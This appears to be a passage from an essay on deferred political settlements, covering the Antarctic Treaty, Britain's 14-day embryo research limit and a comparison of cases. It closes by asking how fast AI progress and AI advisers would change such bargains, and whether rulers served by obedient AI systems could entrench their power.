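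The Antarctic Treaty bans military activity and lets members inspect one another's bases. Scientists gained access to the whole continent, while countries that claimed territory kept their formal claims. The treaty does not require a decision about who owns what. Any voting member has been able to call a review conference since 1991, but none had done so by 2025. Britain and Argentina both stayed in the treaty during their 1982 war over the Falkland Islands.

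In the 1980s Malaysia complained at the United Nations that a small club was deciding the future of Antarctica, which should belong to everyone. The Antarctic Treaty did not address whether anyone could mine there, so its members banned mining in a 1991 protocol. After 2048 it will become easier to call for a review of the ban. Because members decide by consensus, one or two can block new protections, as China and Russia have repeatedly done with marine reserves in the surrounding ocean.

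### The 14-day limit on embryo research

After the first birth from in vitro fertilisation in 1978, governments had to decide what scientists could do with human embryos outside the body. In Britain, a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock reported in 1984. Its members disagreed about whether an early embryo has the moral status of a person. The committee asked how people should treat embryos, without trying to settle when personhood begins. A majority recommended allowing research until the 14th day after fertilisation, shortly before the embryo develops the first trace of a body axis and loses the ability to split into twins. Three of the sixteen members opposed all such research.

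Parliament made the limit law in 1990, and many other countries adopted it. It is the kind of agreement Sunstein described, because people could accept the number for different reasons. Some thought the embryo became an individual at about that point, while others just wanted a line that inspectors could check. Researchers gained legal certainty, and for decades the limit barely restricted their work, because they couldn't keep an embryo alive for much more than a week.

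The 14-day limit on growing human embryos had no expiry date, but advances in technology eventually led to a review. In 2016 two teams grew embryos for 12 to 13 days and stopped because of the rule. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its flat prohibition on going further and recommended public discussion and special review instead. In November 2024 Britain's fertility regulator proposed extending the limit to 28 days, a change that only Parliament can make. Scientists hope to learn why many pregnancies fail during those two extra weeks. They can also now build embryo-like structures from stem cells, and the legal limit generally doesn't apply to these.

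Opponents of embryo research can see this as a broken promise, because they accepted a limit and scientists asked to change it as soon as it became inconvenient. Supporters can answer that the committee chose the limit for the conditions of 1984, and that a provisional rule ought to change through public review. Both descriptions fit the facts, because the committee never said what would justify changing the limit.

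### What made the difference

| Case | Fixed date | Who paid for the delay | Their part in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slave trade | 1808 | Captured Africans | None |
| House gag rule | None | Enslaved people | None |
| Israel | None after 1948 | Mainly people who couldn't marry or divorce | Some could vote |
| India | None for family law | Mainly Muslim women | One member of the assembly |
| Antarctica | None for claims | Almost nobody | Not applicable |
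| Embryo research | None | Patients and, if they count, embryos | Patients could vote |

Setting a date to reopen a dispute seems useful when support for one answer is likely to grow in the meantime, and dangerous when the two sides will still be just as far apart. The 1808 date in the US Constitution worked because most states had already turned against importing slaves. India's 15-year period for English ended in riots because many people still opposed Hindi. The lack of a date in the Antarctic Treaty probably helped, since a deadline would have given each claimant a reason to prepare for a fight.

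Equal power also has a mixed record, since it protects only those who negotiate. In Antarctica the two superpowers could each have ruined the other's plans, and both preferred a freeze. Northern and southern delegates in 1787 were also fairly evenly matched, but they reached a bargain at the expense of enslaved people, who weren't there. Israel's religious parties were much weaker, with only 16 of 120 seats in 1950, but the secular leadership gave them much of what they wanted because it feared a cultural conflict.

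Interim rules lasted longest without serious conflict where waiting did little harm. Antarctica had no permanent residents whom the freeze could oppress, and embryo researchers lost little until 2016. In Israel and India, the delay brought peace between the leaders of rival groups while weaker members of those groups suffered under the interim rule. Both countries may still have been right to wait, because they were fragile new states and forcing the issue might have led to violence. But their leaders could have protected individuals while the larger dispute stayed open, for example by offering civil marriage to anyone who wanted it.

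Even this comparison isn't neutral. Someone who believes that an embryo is a person from conception will think that the 14-day rule also entrenched a wrong against victims who had no part in making the rule. Saying that the delay did little harm assumes an answer to the question Warnock's committee left open. Anyone who said the same of a temporary rule on digital workers would face the same difficulty.

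### Where the comparison with AI fails

These disputes unfolded at the pace of human research and politics. Britain had 32 years between the Warnock report and the first experiments that came close to the limit. If research had gone ten times as fast, Britain would have had about three years. Parliament would still have needed about six to turn the report into law, so scientists would have reached the limit before it was legally binding. The delegates of 1787 could also count on 1808 being fairly similar to their own time, while people who adopt rules for advanced AI can't be sure what they will be regulating in five years.

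Nobody in these cases had an AI adviser. An AI could have told the southern delegates that they were wrong about where the population would grow. It could also have explained a mistake that Ginsburg and Dixon point out, which was to secure a ban on export taxes but allow import taxes, which economists now know have much the same effect. With better advice the delegates would have made fewer errors, but they might have refused to sign. People sometimes agree to postpone a dispute because each side expects to be stronger later, and an accurate forecast would show one of them that it was wrong.

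AI could also make vague agreements harder to reach. India's leaders could accept Article 44 partly because nobody had to spell out what a uniform code would contain. If each side's AI had listed every likely consequence for polygamy, inheritance and divorce, assembly members might have fought over all of them at once. But an AI adviser could have drafted twenty possible codes and found one that protected Muslim women without copying Hindu law. It could also have helped those women put their own case to the assembly, if the members had been willing to listen.

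People could reopen most of these decisions. The House repealed its gag rule, Indian judges restored maintenance for divorced Muslim women, and the Knesset is now undoing laws that an earlier majority passed. This required working courts and legislatures, and Lerner warns that in fragile states an unresolved dispute can lead to renewed violence. Reopening a decision also came too late for many people it had harmed, such as those who died in slavery. But even slaveholders in 1860 couldn't make their rule permanent, because they depended on people who could escape, rebel or join an opposing army. About 180,000 Black soldiers, many of them formerly enslaved, fought for the Union in the Civil War. Rulers whose workers and soldiers were obedient AI systems would not depend on people who could do this.
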